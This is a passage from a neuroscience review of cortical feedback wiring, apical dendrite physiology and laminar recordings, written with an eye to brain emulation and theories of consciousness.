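When Markov and colleagues used the index to estimate a hierarchy, the position of each area was uncertain by one or two levels on a ten-level scale. The index also gave inconsistent results for injections in some frontal, parietal and upper temporal areas. One part of the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, ranked at the same level as V4, far lower than Felleman and Van Essen had placed it. Someone emulating a whole brain could copy all these connections from a sufficiently detailed scan. But anyone who wanted to simplify the wiring and treat feedback differently from feedforward connections would have to classify some connections without clear anatomical guidance.

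### Two feedback streams in the monkey

The macaque's feedback neurons form an upper stream, which starts above layer 4, and a deep stream, which starts below it. In the upper layers, feedback neurons lie just above the feedforward neurons, but in the deep layers the two are mixed.

The upper stream covers shorter distances and is more precise. To measure precision, Markov and colleagues injected two dyes 2 to 3 millimetres apart in V1 and mapped the neurons that each dye labelled in higher areas. The labelled region was on average 12 times larger in the deep layers than in the upper ones, so each point in V1 receives deep feedback from a much wider stretch of cortex. Feedforward neurons in the upper layers are about as precise as the feedback neurons there. Precision therefore depends more on the layer where a connection starts than on whether it is feedforward or feedback.

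The streams also end differently. Combining their results with earlier anterograde studies, Markov and colleagues conclude that in nearby areas, upper-stream axons end in layers 1, 2 and upper 3, while axons from layer 6 end in layer 6. Over long distances, both end mainly in layer 1. An emulation that merged the streams would lose the difference between precise local feedback and diffuse distant feedback. However, an emulation could keep that difference without layers by giving two sets of neurons in a flat sheet the appropriate reach and precision.

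Individual neurons rarely send both feedforward and feedback projections. V2 sends feedback to V1 and feedforward projections to V4, but when Markov and colleagues injected one dye into V1 and another into V4, fewer than 1 per cent of the labelled neurons in V2 contained both. In areas above V4, where projections to V1 and V4 are both feedback, the figure rose from 6 to 30 per cent with distance up the hierarchy, so a single neuron may send the same feedback to several areas.

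To see which layers these neurons can receive input from, the researchers filled 46 of them in V2 with a stain that revealed their dendrites. Four of the nine feedforward neurons in layer 5 had apical dendrites that reached layer 1, but the apical dendrites of the feedback neurons in layers 5 and 6 did not reach it.

Layer 6 feedback neurons are a problem for any account that equates apical input with feedback. They are the largest group of feedback neurons, and their apical dendrites reach layer 4, where feedforward axons end. Feedback from the deep layers of higher areas can arrive in layer 6, near their cell bodies. The usual arrangement may therefore be roughly reversed in these cells, with feedforward signals on the apical dendrite and feedback lower down. A design could still give them two separate inputs, but it should not assume that the apical one always carries feedback.

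### Which parts of the pattern hold in other species

The separation of feedback and feedforward neurons into different upper layers does not seem to hold in mice. *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication* (D'Souza and Burkhalter, 2017) reviews a tracing study of LM, the mouse visual area next to V1. Neurons projecting down to V1 were mixed with neurons projecting up to a higher area, mostly in layers 2 to 4, but very few neurons projected to both. This suggests that an emulation, like the mouse brain, could use separate cells for the two directions without putting them in separate layers.

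Other mouse data point to a larger role for the deep layers. Weiler, Teichert and Margrie (2025), in *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route for intra- and interhemispheric feedback*, injected a retrograde virus into the primary visual, whisker or motor cortex of 18 mice. The virus labelled several hundred thousand neurons, about 80 per cent of them in the same hemisphere as the injection. Layer 6 was the largest single source of input to the visual and motor areas, and it shared that position with other layers in the whisker area. The deep layers supplied an even larger share of the input from the opposite hemisphere.

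One reviewer suspected that the virus might enter layer 6 axons more easily than axons from other layers. In reply, Weiler and colleagues cited results from two conventional tracers, which also showed layer 6 to be the main source of one of these connections. Another reviewer pointed out that layers 2/3 and 5 together supply more neurons than layer 6, and the researchers replaced the word "dominates" in their title and abstract. All three injected areas are primary areas, which receive mostly feedback from the rest of the cortex, so the balance may differ in other areas. These results need not conflict with the findings on V1's neighbour LM, because Weiler and colleagues counted input from about 40 areas, not just one.

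The layers where feedforward axons end vary more between species than the layers where feedback axons end. According to D'Souza and Burkhalter, axons from V1 of the cat to two neighbouring areas are densest in layers 2 and 3, with much weaker input to layer 4. In rats, similar axons spread about equally over layers 2 to 5. The macaque scheme, applied strictly, would classify the cat connections as feedback and the rat ones as lateral, although both carry signals away from V1. Feedback in rats is densest in layers 1 and 6. D'Souza and Burkhalter consider it common to mammals that feedback is concentrated in layer 1.

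Layering also varies within one brain. In primates, V1 has the most clearly defined layers, while parts of the temporal pole, at the far end of the visual system, have no layer 4. Barbas, Zikopoulos and John (2022), in *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, argue that a connection's pattern depends on how the layering of the two areas it links compares. A connection from an area with simpler layering to one with more elaborate layering looks like feedback, and areas with similar layering exchange connections that span many layers. In the macaque, for example, axons from area 32 in the frontal lobe end in layer 1 of one frontal area but in all layers of a visual area whose layering resembles that of area 32. Copying a brain's feedback would therefore mean copying different patterns for different pairs of areas.

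### What else reaches layer 1

Layer 1 receives other signals besides feedback, so an emulation could not assume that every input to the tuft comes from a higher area. Rockland notes that feedforward axons from V2 to MT end in layer 1 as well as layer 4. In macaques, some cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay for signals from the eyes, send axons to layer 1 of V1. In mice, the same nucleus also sends axons to layer 1, and another part of the thalamus supplies information there about the animal's running.

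Feedback also reaches layers other than layer 1. Axons from V2 and MT to V1 often have side branches in layer 5, so a single feedback neuron can deliver its signal at more than one depth. Nobody knows how common such neurons are or which cells the branches contact. A model that assigns each feedback axon to one layer would deliver this signal at only one of those depths.

Rockland also lists several areas of the temporal lobe, including TEO, that project to V1 but receive no direct connection from it. In Lamme's theory, this feedback would count only as part of a longer loop through areas such as V2.

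Layer 1 is organised horizontally as well as by depth. In mouse V1 it contains alternating zones that are rich or poor in one type of receptor for acetylcholine, a chemical involved in arousal and attention. *Interdigitating Modules for Visual Processing During Locomotion and Rest in Mouse V1* describes tracing in which feedback axons from a motor area favoured the receptor-poor zones, as did the apical dendrites of V1 neurons that project back to that area. An emulation that put every axon in the correct layer could therefore still connect them to the wrong neighbours.

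### Looped neurons and the dendrites that feedback contacts

The dendrites in those zones belong to **looped neurons**, which project back to the area that sends them input. These cells are especially relevant to recurrent processing theory because they could send a signal directly back to its source. *Laminar-specific cortico-cortical loops in mouse visual cortex* reports an optogenetic test of whether feedback favours them. Researchers made the axons from a higher visual area respond to light and injected a retrograde tracer into the same area to mark the V1 neurons projecting there. A second tracer marked V1 neurons that projected elsewhere, either to another visual area, to the midbrain or to the thalamus. The researchers then recorded from pairs of neighbouring cells in the same layer, one looped and one not.

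In layer 5, looped cells and cells projecting to a different visual area received about the same amount of feedback overall, but looped cells received more of it on their tufts. When the feedback came from the lateral visual areas, 23 per cent of a looped cell's measured feedback arrived in layer 1, compared with 11 per cent for a cell projecting elsewhere. For feedback from the medial visual areas, the shares were 18 and 9 per cent. Differences in dendrite shape cannot explain this, because cells projecting to the lateral areas received a larger share of their lateral feedback in layer 1 than cells projecting to the medial areas did, but a smaller share of their medial feedback.

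Even in looped cells, at least three quarters of the measured feedback arrived below layer 1. The true share on the tuft is probably higher than measured, since the method underestimates distant input, but feedback clearly reaches other parts of these cells too. Feedforward axons also contacted the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells, mostly lower on the trunk. A model with feedback only on the tuft and feedforward input only near the cell body would therefore oversimplify the mouse cortex.

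Cells that project to the midbrain have thicker apical dendrites and more dendrite in layer 1 than looped cells, yet they received less feedback there. Physiologists understand these thick dendrites better than the thin ones of looped cells. Applying theories of apical amplification to loops between visual areas therefore requires assuming that the thinner dendrites work in a similar way. Cells that project to the midbrain may get more of their context from frontal areas, which provide them with relatively more input.

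The preference for looped cells varied with the layer. Feedback did not favour them in layers 2 and 3. In layer 6, feedback from the medial areas favoured them near the cell body, not on the apical dendrite. When the researchers activated this feedback without the blocking drugs, it raised the voltage of looped layer 6 cells by an average of 10.2 millivolts, compared with 4.3 in their neighbours. It also made the looped cells fire more when an electrode was already exciting them. So selective feedback can influence a loop without ending in layer 1.

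These experiments showed that populations of neurons form loops, but not whether individual cells do. The light activated axons from many neurons at once, so the researchers could not tell whether a V1 cell received input from the same cells it contacted in the higher area.

Galloni, Ye and Rancz (2022), in *Dendritic domain-specific sampling of long-range axons*, tested Peters' rule more directly. They mapped input from seven regions onto thick-tufted layer 5 cells in the medial visual cortex of mice. For each region, they multiplied the density of its axons at each depth by the density of the cells' dendrites to predict the input from overlap alone. The working synapses were much more selective than predicted and often departed from the textbook pattern. Tracing also showed that input from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, came almost entirely from layers 2 and 3, whereas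 long-distance feedback in the macaque comes mainly from the deep layers.

### What electron microscopy adds

Electron microscopy can show which cell a synapse contacts, and on which branch of its dendrites. The largest such dataset for the visual cortex comes from the MICrONS project, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in V1 and three higher areas while a mouse watched videos, then reconstructed the same tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. They also traced some neurons' axons from one area to another.

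Researchers dispute whether feedback must match a cell's feedforward input. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses to natural videos are more likely to connect, both within an area and through feedback between areas. This supports the idea that the wiring itself supplies a rough match. An emulation that placed connections in the correct layers but chose partner cells at random within them would lose this match.

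The same tissue provides another reason not to infer a synapse's position on a cell from its cortical depth. *Local Dendritic Landscape of Mouse V1*, a 2025 preprint, maps 4,968 excitatory synapses onto apical and basal dendrites. In layers 2 to 6, the large majority were on basal dendrites. An axon in layer 2 or 3 therefore does not necessarily contact the apical dendrites that pass through that layer. The sample covers excitatory synapses in general, so feedback synapses could differ.

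### Why the wiring does not settle what consciousness needs

The best-supported general rule is that feedback favours layer 1 and largely avoids layer 4. By this rule, the simplified model, which puts all its feedback on layer 4 cell bodies, has the wrong wiring for a monkey or a mouse. In macaques, the layer where feedback starts tends to depend on distance, with clear exceptions. The separation of feedback and feedforward neurons into different upper layers appears to be a species difference. If mice have visual experiences without it, that separation is not necessary for visual experience in general. The full-layer reading could still hold, because it requires each emulation to have the same arrangement as the animal it copies.

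But a regular pattern may exist for reasons other than its usefulness for experience. Barbas and colleagues suggest that differences in layering, and the connections that go with them, arise because cortical areas develop at different times. Layers might also help a growing brain bring the right axons and dendrites together. A programmer can specify each connection directly, so an emulation would not need layers for that purpose.

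Anatomical tracing also doesn't establish what a connection does. *Shaping the Cortical Landscape* uses "feedback" only as an anatomical label, because a pathway from a higher area does not always respond to signals from below. Such a pathway also does not always merely modulate those signals. Markov and colleagues cite an experiment in cats in which some cells in the upper layers of V1 kept responding to images after experimenters inactivated their input from the thalamus. The responses stopped when the experimenters removed V2. Connections that anatomists class as feedback therefore appear to have driven those cells, as feedforward connections would.

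Tracing is also limited because wiring changes little from moment to moment, while consciousness can change within seconds. An anatomist would find nearly the same feedback axons in an animal's V1 whether it had been awake or anaesthetised, and whether it had just seen a faint stimulus or missed it. Layer-specific wiring therefore cannot be sufficient for experience. To test whether it is necessary, researchers must examine what the connections do when they are active and what happens when they are arranged differently.

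## Experiments on how apical dendrites use feedback

Feedback to a tuft in layer 1 influences other neurons only if it changes what the receiving cell sends along its axon, which starts near the cell body and may be half a millimetre deeper. Physiologists have shown, mostly in slices of rodent cortex, how a signal can cover that distance. It is less certain whether this happens regularly in living animals and whether perception depends on it.

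### Why input to the tuft needs help

A neuron fires when the voltage near its cell body crosses a threshold. An excitatory synapse raises the voltage in the dendrite around it, but the signal weakens as it spreads because charge leaks out through the membrane. If the signal halved every 100 micrometres, 10 millivolts in the dendrite would shrink to about 0.6 millivolts at a cell body 400 micrometres away. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread and highly correlated somato-dendritic activity in cortical layer 5 neurons*, imaged layer 5 cell bodies in mouse V1 about 530 micrometres below the surface, so these neurons' synapses in layer 1 are more than 400 micrometres from their cell bodies.

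In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in anaesthetised mice, though in the basal dendrites of layer 2/3 cells rather than in tufts. They used a voltage-sensitive fluorescent protein and an electrode in the cell body. The synapses were on average about 100 micrometres from the cell body. When the rest of the cell was quiet, a synaptic event raised the voltage by an estimated 23 millivolts in the spine, the small knob that carries the synapse, and by 15 in the dendrite next to it. The voltage at the cell body rose by only 0.6 millivolts, well below the 2.7 predicted by passive spread. When other inputs were also active, it rose by about 15 millivolts. So isolated inputs have little effect on the cell body even when they arrive on nearby branches, and the tuft is not the only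 part of a neuron that is electrically remote from the cell body.

Dendrites can compensate by producing their own spikes. One type depends on NMDA receptors, which pass current only when the transmitter glutamate is present and the voltage is already raised. If several neighbouring synapses are active together, current through some receptors raises the voltage and lets others open. The resulting **NMDA spike** stays mostly within one thin branch and makes the cell fire at most once.

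Several NMDA spikes together can set off a **calcium spike** near the top of the apical trunk, where there are many voltage-sensitive calcium channels. The calcium spike lasts more than 10 milliseconds and can make the cell body fire a burst. According to *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration*, pyramidal cells with shorter apical dendrites have weaker calcium spikes, which produce only a single output spike. An emulation therefore couldn't safely give every pyramidal neuron the bursting behaviour of the large layer 5 cells.

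### How one spike becomes a burst

In 1999 Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann described how input at the two ends of a layer 5 cell can combine, a process called **backpropagation-activated calcium firing**. Input near the cell body makes the cell fire one spike, which travels along the axon and also back up the apical dendrite. If it meets input to the tuft there, the two together set off a calcium spike, which spreads down to the cell body and makes it fire several more times. According to *Modeling the calcium spike as a threshold triggered fixed waveform*, the original experiments showed that the two inputs must arrive within 20 to 30 milliseconds of each other. With the best timing, setting off a calcium spike takes only half as much current to the tuft as it would without the spike from the cell body.

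Suppose an apical tuft needs 2 units of current to start a calcium spike on its own, but only 1 unit when a spike travels back from the cell body. Feedback of 1.2 units then does not start a calcium spike in a silent cell, but it turns a single spike into a burst if sensory input has just made the cell fire. Feedback of 2.5 units starts a calcium spike either way. The same dendrite can therefore modulate the cell's response to sensory input when feedback is moderate and drive the cell when feedback is strong. The effect of strong feedback might help explain how imagery could work without sensory input.

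However, a burst doesn't prove that feedback has arrived. *Effects of Calcium Spikes in the Layer 5 Pyramidal Neuron* describes how three or more pulses of input to the cell body can also trigger a calcium spike if they follow each other quickly enough.

In a slice, the experimenter controls when each input arrives, but in a living brain feedback may arrive too late to coincide with the sensory signal. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* cites a touch experiment in which the delay between the first sensory signal and the feedback was too long. The mechanism could still work if the sensory response lasted until the feedback arrived, or if the feedback were strong enough to act alone. *Touch-evoked traveling waves establish a translaminar spacetime code* (2025) links late feedback to dendritic spikes more directly. Touching the whiskers produced a late wave of activity in the mouse whisker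 cortex, and silencing the motor cortex abolished it. Calcium spikes in layer 5 dendrites were sharper when the late wave was prominent.

*Double-μPeriscope, a tool for multilayer optical recordings, optogenetic stimulations or both* describes a device for lighting several layers at once and reports a test of backpropagation-activated firing in living mice. Stimulating layer 5 cell bodies and then the dendrites in layer 1 produced more spikes than stimulating either place alone. Backpropagation-activated firing predicts this result, but simple addition of the two inputs would also produce it. A stronger test would be to check whether the combined response exceeded the sum of the separate ones.

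Apical dendrites also receive input that isn't feedback. In rats, the thalamic axons that carry whisker signals to layer 4 also contact the part of the apical dendrite where calcium spikes begin. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* (2025) concludes that this input helps couple the two ends of the cell. A sensory signal could therefore reach both input zones at once.

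### Inhibitory cells that control the dendrite

Two groups of inhibitory neurons act strongly on apical dendrites. Cells containing the protein somatostatin send axons up to the tufts. NDNF cells, named for a protein they produce, lie in layer 1. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports that activating NDNF cells with light reduced dendritic activity more than expected from the activity of the cell bodies.

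The effect of inhibition depends on where it reaches the dendrite. According to *The dendritic engram*, inhibition near a branching point can prevent a dendritic spike from starting or stop excitation from reaching nearby branches. Lower on the trunk, it can stop a calcium spike that has already begun from affecting the cell body. Larkum and colleagues showed this in slices by injecting a current that lowered the voltage there, after which calcium spikes no longer made the cell fire. A two-compartment model neuron can imitate both effects, one by reducing activity in the apical compartment and the other by weakening its link to the cell body. But it cannot inhibit one branch of the tuft without inhibiting the others.

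### What feedback from LM does in mouse V1

Most of the slice experiments used electrodes in place of feedback axons. In *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, Fişek and colleagues activated real feedback neurons in living mice. They worked with layer 5 cells that project to other cortical areas. In the first experiment, these cells in both V1 and the higher visual area LM could be activated with light and carried a fluorescent calcium sensor. Calcium enters a neuron when it is active, so the sensor shows which cells respond. While the mice watched gratings, the researchers stimulated clusters of 6 to 14 neurons in one area and looked for changes in the other. They stimulated 129 clusters in LM and 180 in V1.

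V1 cells that responded less during LM stimulation tended to represent the same part of the visual field as the stimulated LM cells, while those that responded more tended to represent parts further away. However, both kinds of cell occurred over a wide range of distances. The effects were sparse. On average, stimulating an LM cluster increased the response of 1.3 detected V1 cells and reduced that of 1.7. Stimulating V1 and recording in LM revealed no such spatial pattern.

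Fişek and colleagues relate the suppression to models in which higher areas subtract what they already predict. The facilitation might help neurons combine a stimulus with its surroundings, which is close to the perceptual organisation that Lamme considers essential. However, the experiment did not test whether the mice could separate a figure from its background. Feedback from another source may follow a different rule. Fişek and colleagues cite earlier work in which input from the cingulate cortex, in the frontal part of the brain, facilitated V1 cells representing the same place and suppressed those around them.

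The researchers then imaged 24 tuft branches of 13 V1 neurons and saw 50 local events in 13 branches of 9 neurons. In each event, at least two spines and a short stretch of dendrite became active while the part of the branch nearer the cell body did not. The events averaged 11.2 micrometres wide, similar to NMDA spikes in slices. They were most common when a grating covered the area around the cell's receptive field but left the centre empty, which should recruit facilitating feedback. They were less common with small central gratings or a ring, but the difference between the empty-centre grating and a full-screen grating was not statistically reliable.

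A visual stimulus activates many pathways, so the researchers next stimulated LM directly while imaging dendrites in V1. Activating clusters of up to 25 targets reduced the average calcium signal in 71 dendrites. The average response was above zero in only 0.7 per cent of random samples that each contained a fifth of the data. This suggests that many LM neurons contribute to suppression but only a few to facilitation.

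To find those few, the researchers stimulated small random groups of cells until they identified 34 spines, on 26 V1 neurons, that responded reliably to particular LM targets. In 4 of the 26 neurons, stimulation also triggered local events like those seen during vision, on one to five trials per neuron. More generally, stimulation increased calcium signals in the branch with the responding spine by 10.8 per cent relative to another part of the cell.

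These results show most directly that cortical feedback can engage active dendrites. They don't establish that LM is necessary for dendritic events, that its natural activity often triggers them, or that a local event changes the cell's output. They also show that the simple formula for amplification, *f*(*s*) × (1 + *g*(*a*)), needs a correction. If *g*(*a*) is always positive, feedback can only strengthen a response. To represent LM's suppressive effect, *g*(*a*) would have to be negative for some inputs, or the model would need separate inhibitory cells.

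The effect of feedback also changes with behaviour. When the mice ran, both excitatory and inhibitory transmitter signals in layer 1 of V1 increased. According to Fişek and colleagues, input to the apical dendrites had less effect on the cells' output during running, and input to the basal dendrites had more. An emulation with the right connections but a fixed strength of apical amplification could therefore reproduce cortical activity accurately for a resting mouse but not for a running one.

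### Apical dendrites and the detection of touch

In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report slight movements of a whisker by licking. Some movements were easy to detect, some were too weak, and some were near the limit, so they could plot how detection rose with strength. During the task, they imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the whisker area of the cortex. They report that dendritic activity in a subset of these cells was correlated with the threshold for detection.

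For whisker movements near the threshold, the dendritic signal predicted whether the mouse would respond. Takahashi and colleagues also recorded spikes at the cell bodies. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* reports that bursts of these spikes distinguished trials with a lick from trials without one, whether or not the whisker had moved. The bursts therefore corresponded more closely to the mouse's report than to the physical stimulus.

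The researchers then suppressed the dendritic activity with a drug, which made detection less likely. Increasing the activity with light made detection more likely, but it also caused false alarms, in which the mouse licked although nothing had touched the whisker. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* calls it "bold but highly plausible" that the mouse experienced an illusory touch in these cases.

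False alarms can also mean that an animal has become more ready to respond. Suppose a mouse licks on 50 per cent of trials with a faint touch and on 10 per cent of trials without one, and a treatment raises these rates to 70 and 22 per cent. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here *d*′ is about 1.3 before and after the treatment. The mouse detects more touches, but it is no better at telling touch from no touch. An illusory touch would also raise both rates, so behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right.

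The second Takahashi study, *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues, 2020), makes this problem more pressing. It used genetically modified mice to separate layer 5 cells that project to other cortical areas from those that project below the cortex. Dendritic activation in the cells projecting below the cortex "almost exclusively determined" detection. These cells project to the higher-order thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex, but also to the striatum and the superior colliculus, which help to select and control movements. A mouse needs such structures to report a stimulus by licking, so the cells might matter more for the report than for the experience.

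*Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus* (2026) supports that concern. Inactivating the whisker cortex or the superior colliculus shifted the mice's choice bias similarly. The superior colliculus also receives whisker signals directly from the brainstem. It provides a plausible path from cortical activity to a biased response, though this doesn't refute a role for apical dendrites in experience.

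*Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* followed tufts in the whisker cortex as mice learned to distinguish two directions of movement. Rewarded training made the tufts more selective for the directions, but repeated exposure to the same stimuli did not. Mice presumably feel their whiskers before training, so a dendritic signal in a trained mouse may partly reflect what the touch has come to mean rather than the feeling itself. An experiment with no trained response would avoid this problem, but researchers would have no report to compare with the dendritic signal.

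The restriction to cells projecting below the cortex also makes these results harder to combine with recurrent processing theory, because the looped neurons that connect visual areas with each other belong to the other class. Fişek and colleagues studied that class, so the best evidence about cortical feedback and the best evidence about detection come from different cells. A loop through the higher-order thalamus could connect the two classes, but an emulation of only the cortex would then lack part of the loop.

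### Dendrites under anaesthesia

Suzuki and Larkum (2020), in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, tested whether input to apical dendrites could still make layer 5 cells fire under general anaesthesia. In awake mice, stimulating the distal dendrites with light made the cell bodies fire strongly. Three anaesthetics blocked this effect. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) identifies them as ketamine, isoflurane and urethane. Because the light stimulated the dendrites directly, weaker feedback from higher areas could not by itself explain the block.

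Suzuki and Larkum reproduced the decoupling without an anaesthetic, either by blocking two families of receptors, one for glutamate and one for acetylcholine, or by inactivating the higher-order thalamus. The link between dendrite and cell body therefore depends on chemical signals as well as on the cell's shape. This finding is a stronger reason than anatomy alone to include the thalamus in an emulation, and it is the main experimental basis for the link in dendritic integration theory.

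*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* later reported something similar in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation. Anaesthesia reduced dendritic activity by more than the fall in activity at the cell bodies would predict. In the experiment with the multilayer light device, however, combined stimulation increased firing in anaesthetised mice. The results may be compatible, because that experiment also stimulated the cell bodies, and a dendrite too weakly linked to make a cell fire on its own might still add some spikes.

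Whether decoupling causes unconsciousness is harder to establish, because anaesthetics have many effects. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that different anaesthetics synchronized the firing of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in mice, but not of any other cortical cell type. This points to the same cells but a different mechanism. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) reviews effects earlier in the sensory pathway. In rats, for example, high concentrations of isoflurane shortened the thalamus's sustained responses to whisker movement to brief ones, so sensory signals may not reach the cortex intact.

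Inactivating the higher-order thalamus could help separate these possibilities, because it decouples cells without a general anaesthetic. If an animal with widespread decoupling still perceived normally, coupling could not be necessary for perception. A local treatment cannot answer this question, because the rest of the cortex would remain coupled.

### Do tuft and cell body act separately in awake animals?

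In awake mice, the tuft is rarely active when the cell body is silent, though one might expect this to happen often if the tuft has its own input. Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, imaged calcium at several depths within single cells. They found that 98.6 per cent of calcium events in the tuft had a counterpart at the cell body, but only about 60 per cent of events at the cell body had one in the tuft. When one branch of a tuft was active, the others almost always were too, and fewer than 3 per cent of events were specific to one branch.

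Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found the same close relationship on the apical trunk, just below the tuft. They detected dendritic activity in 156 of 157 cells with active cell bodies. After they weighted each event by size and duration, about 97 per cent of the activity occurred in both the dendrite and the cell body. In both studies, visual stimuli and running increased activity without changing the coupling.

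One explanation is that activity in the tuft mostly reflects firing at the cell body. Fast bursts travel back up the dendrite and cause calcium spikes, while slower firing fades on the way, which would explain why some events never reach the tuft. In slices, Francioni and colleagues detected dendritic signals from cell-body stimulation only when the cells fired faster than about 50 times a second. But stimulating layer 1 also produced paired signals whenever it made the cell fire at least twice, so a paired event may have started in either the tuft or the cell body. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues favour the view that active dendrites contribute widely to the output of cells in awake animals, not only during rare coincidences.

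Calcium imaging is too slow to decide between these explanations. Francioni and colleagues recorded each depth 4.8 times a second and counted two events as paired if they fell within a window of about three seconds. Although 95 per cent of pairs were within 0.56 seconds, backpropagation-activated firing depends on differences of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Calcium signals also miss small changes in voltage, including those caused by inhibition. New voltage sensors may help. *Designer indicators for two-photon recording of subthreshold voltage dynamics* (2026) includes simultaneous recordings from 16 layer 5 cell bodies and 44 of their dendrites in living mice. Each image took 14 to 50 milliseconds, which is barely fast enough to show whether the cell body or the dendrite was active first.

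The rare local events that Fişek and colleagues saw may be compatible with the high coupling. An 11-micrometre event is easy to miss, especially during a calcium signal that fills the whole tuft. The cells also differed. Francioni and colleagues mostly imaged cells with thick tufts, which tend to project below the cortex, and spikes travel back up the dendrites of these cells more efficiently, according to *Neocortical layer 5 subclasses*.

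Outside the visual cortex, tufts and cell bodies can also carry different information. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained mice to lick left or right after a sound, then moved the targets so that the old movement often failed. They imaged frontal cells that project below the cortex. At the signal to lick, tuft activity mainly followed the signal, while cell body activity also followed the timing of the movement. After a failed lick, some tufts were especially active if the mouse then corrected itself, but the cell bodies had no matching response.

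A signal that weakens as it spreads from the cell body could explain why the tufts carried less information about movement, but not why they carried more about corrections. But Scheib and colleagues imaged tufts and cell bodies on alternate days, so they compared two populations rather than the tuft and cell body of the same cell. If later recordings confirm the difference within single cells, that would be good evidence that the tuft can process its input separately in a behaving animal.

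### Human dendrites

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018), Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues compared layer 5 cells from humans and rats by recording directly from their dendrites. Human cells are larger, and their dendrites have fewer ion channels per unit area of membrane. In the human cells, input to the distant dendrites excited the cell body less than in rat cells, even when it produced a dendritic spike, and the human cells fired fewer bursts.

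Human cells seem to have more of the separation that the separate-input reading requires than rat cells do, but less of the modulation, at least through bursts. The slices lacked the continuous chemical and thalamic signals that keep the two ends of the cell linked in an awake mouse, so they may underestimate this modulation in a living person. But the rat cells were also in slices, so the missing signals cannot easily explain the difference between the species.

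Human dendrites may also do things that rodent dendrites don't. *Local processors* (2026) describes a type of calcium spike in human cortical dendrites that can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. More input to such a dendrite can produce a smaller response, so a formula in which amplification always grows with feedback could not describe it. An emulation of a human brain that used two-compartment neurons fitted to rat data would keep the inputs separate, but might give them the wrong effects.

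### Separate inputs and cortical depth

The evidence for separate inputs is strong in rodent layer 5 cells. The same current in the tuft may do little or produce a burst, depending on whether the cell has just fired, and a point neuron that only adds up its inputs cannot reproduce that. The evidence is weaker for ordinary vision, since feedback rarely produced local dendritic spikes in the cells that Fişek and colleagues tested. The claim that consciousness requires separate inputs rests on experiments on licking and anaesthesia, and both sets of results have other explanations. Marvan and colleagues describe direct evidence for their theory as "extremely challenging" to obtain, because it requires recording the exchange between the parts of a single neuron.

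None of these experiments tests the full-layer reading. Takahashi and colleagues changed the activity of dendrites, and Suzuki and Larkum tested whether dendrites could still affect the cell body. Neither team moved a dendrite to another layer or kept it in layer 1 while removing its electrical separation from the cell body. In a normal layer 5 cell, the tuft is both near the surface and electrically separated from the cell body, so a treatment that affects the tuft cannot show which of these matters. A drug in layer 1 may also act on nearby axons and inhibitory cells, which makes it even harder to attribute the result to the dendrite's position.

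The known mechanisms depend on ion channels, distance along the dendrite and the timing of inputs. If a modeller moved the apical compartment to layer 4 but kept its inputs and electrical properties the same, nothing in these experiments suggests that the cell would respond differently. To test this in an animal, researchers would need pyramidal cells whose apical dendrites end at an unusual depth but still receive feedback.

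## Recordings across cortical layers during perception

Experiments on dendrites show what feedback can do to a single cell, while recordings across the full depth of the cortex show which layers receive input, and when, during perception. Most of these recordings are from V1, taken with electrodes in monkeys and brain scanners in people.

### Measuring activity by depth

Physiologists record from all the layers at once by lowering a thin probe straight down through the cortex. A typical probe has 24 contacts 100 micrometres apart, so it spans 2.3 millimetres. Each contact picks up spikes from nearby neurons. It also picks up slower voltage changes, called the local field potential, which come mostly from synaptic input. The local field potential spreads through the tissue, so a contact in layer 2 may also pick up activity from layer 5.

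**Current source density** analysis removes much of this spread. Where positive charge flows into neurons, physiologists speak of a sink, and where it flows out again, of a source. If φ(*x*) is the voltage at depth *x*, *h* the spacing used for the calculation and σ the conductivity of the tissue, then

CSD(*x*) = −σ × [φ(*x* − *h*) − 2φ(*x*) + φ(*x* + *h*)] / *h*².

Suppose three neighbouring contacts read −100, −150 and −200 microvolts. The bracket comes to −100 + 300 − 200 = 0, so there is no sink at the middle contact, and its voltage reflects activity elsewhere. If the contacts read −100, −200 and −100, the bracket comes to 200 and the CSD is negative, which marks a sink at the middle contact.

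A sink shows where current enters cells, but it doesn't identify the cells or the axons that drive the current. A sink in layer 1 may lie on the tuft of a layer 5 cell, and one in layer 2 may come from horizontal connections instead of feedback. Strong sinks can also hide weak ones. The thalamus sends some axons to layer 6 of V1. In *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory on activity*, van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema (2017) could not detect this input because the sink in layer 4 was stronger.

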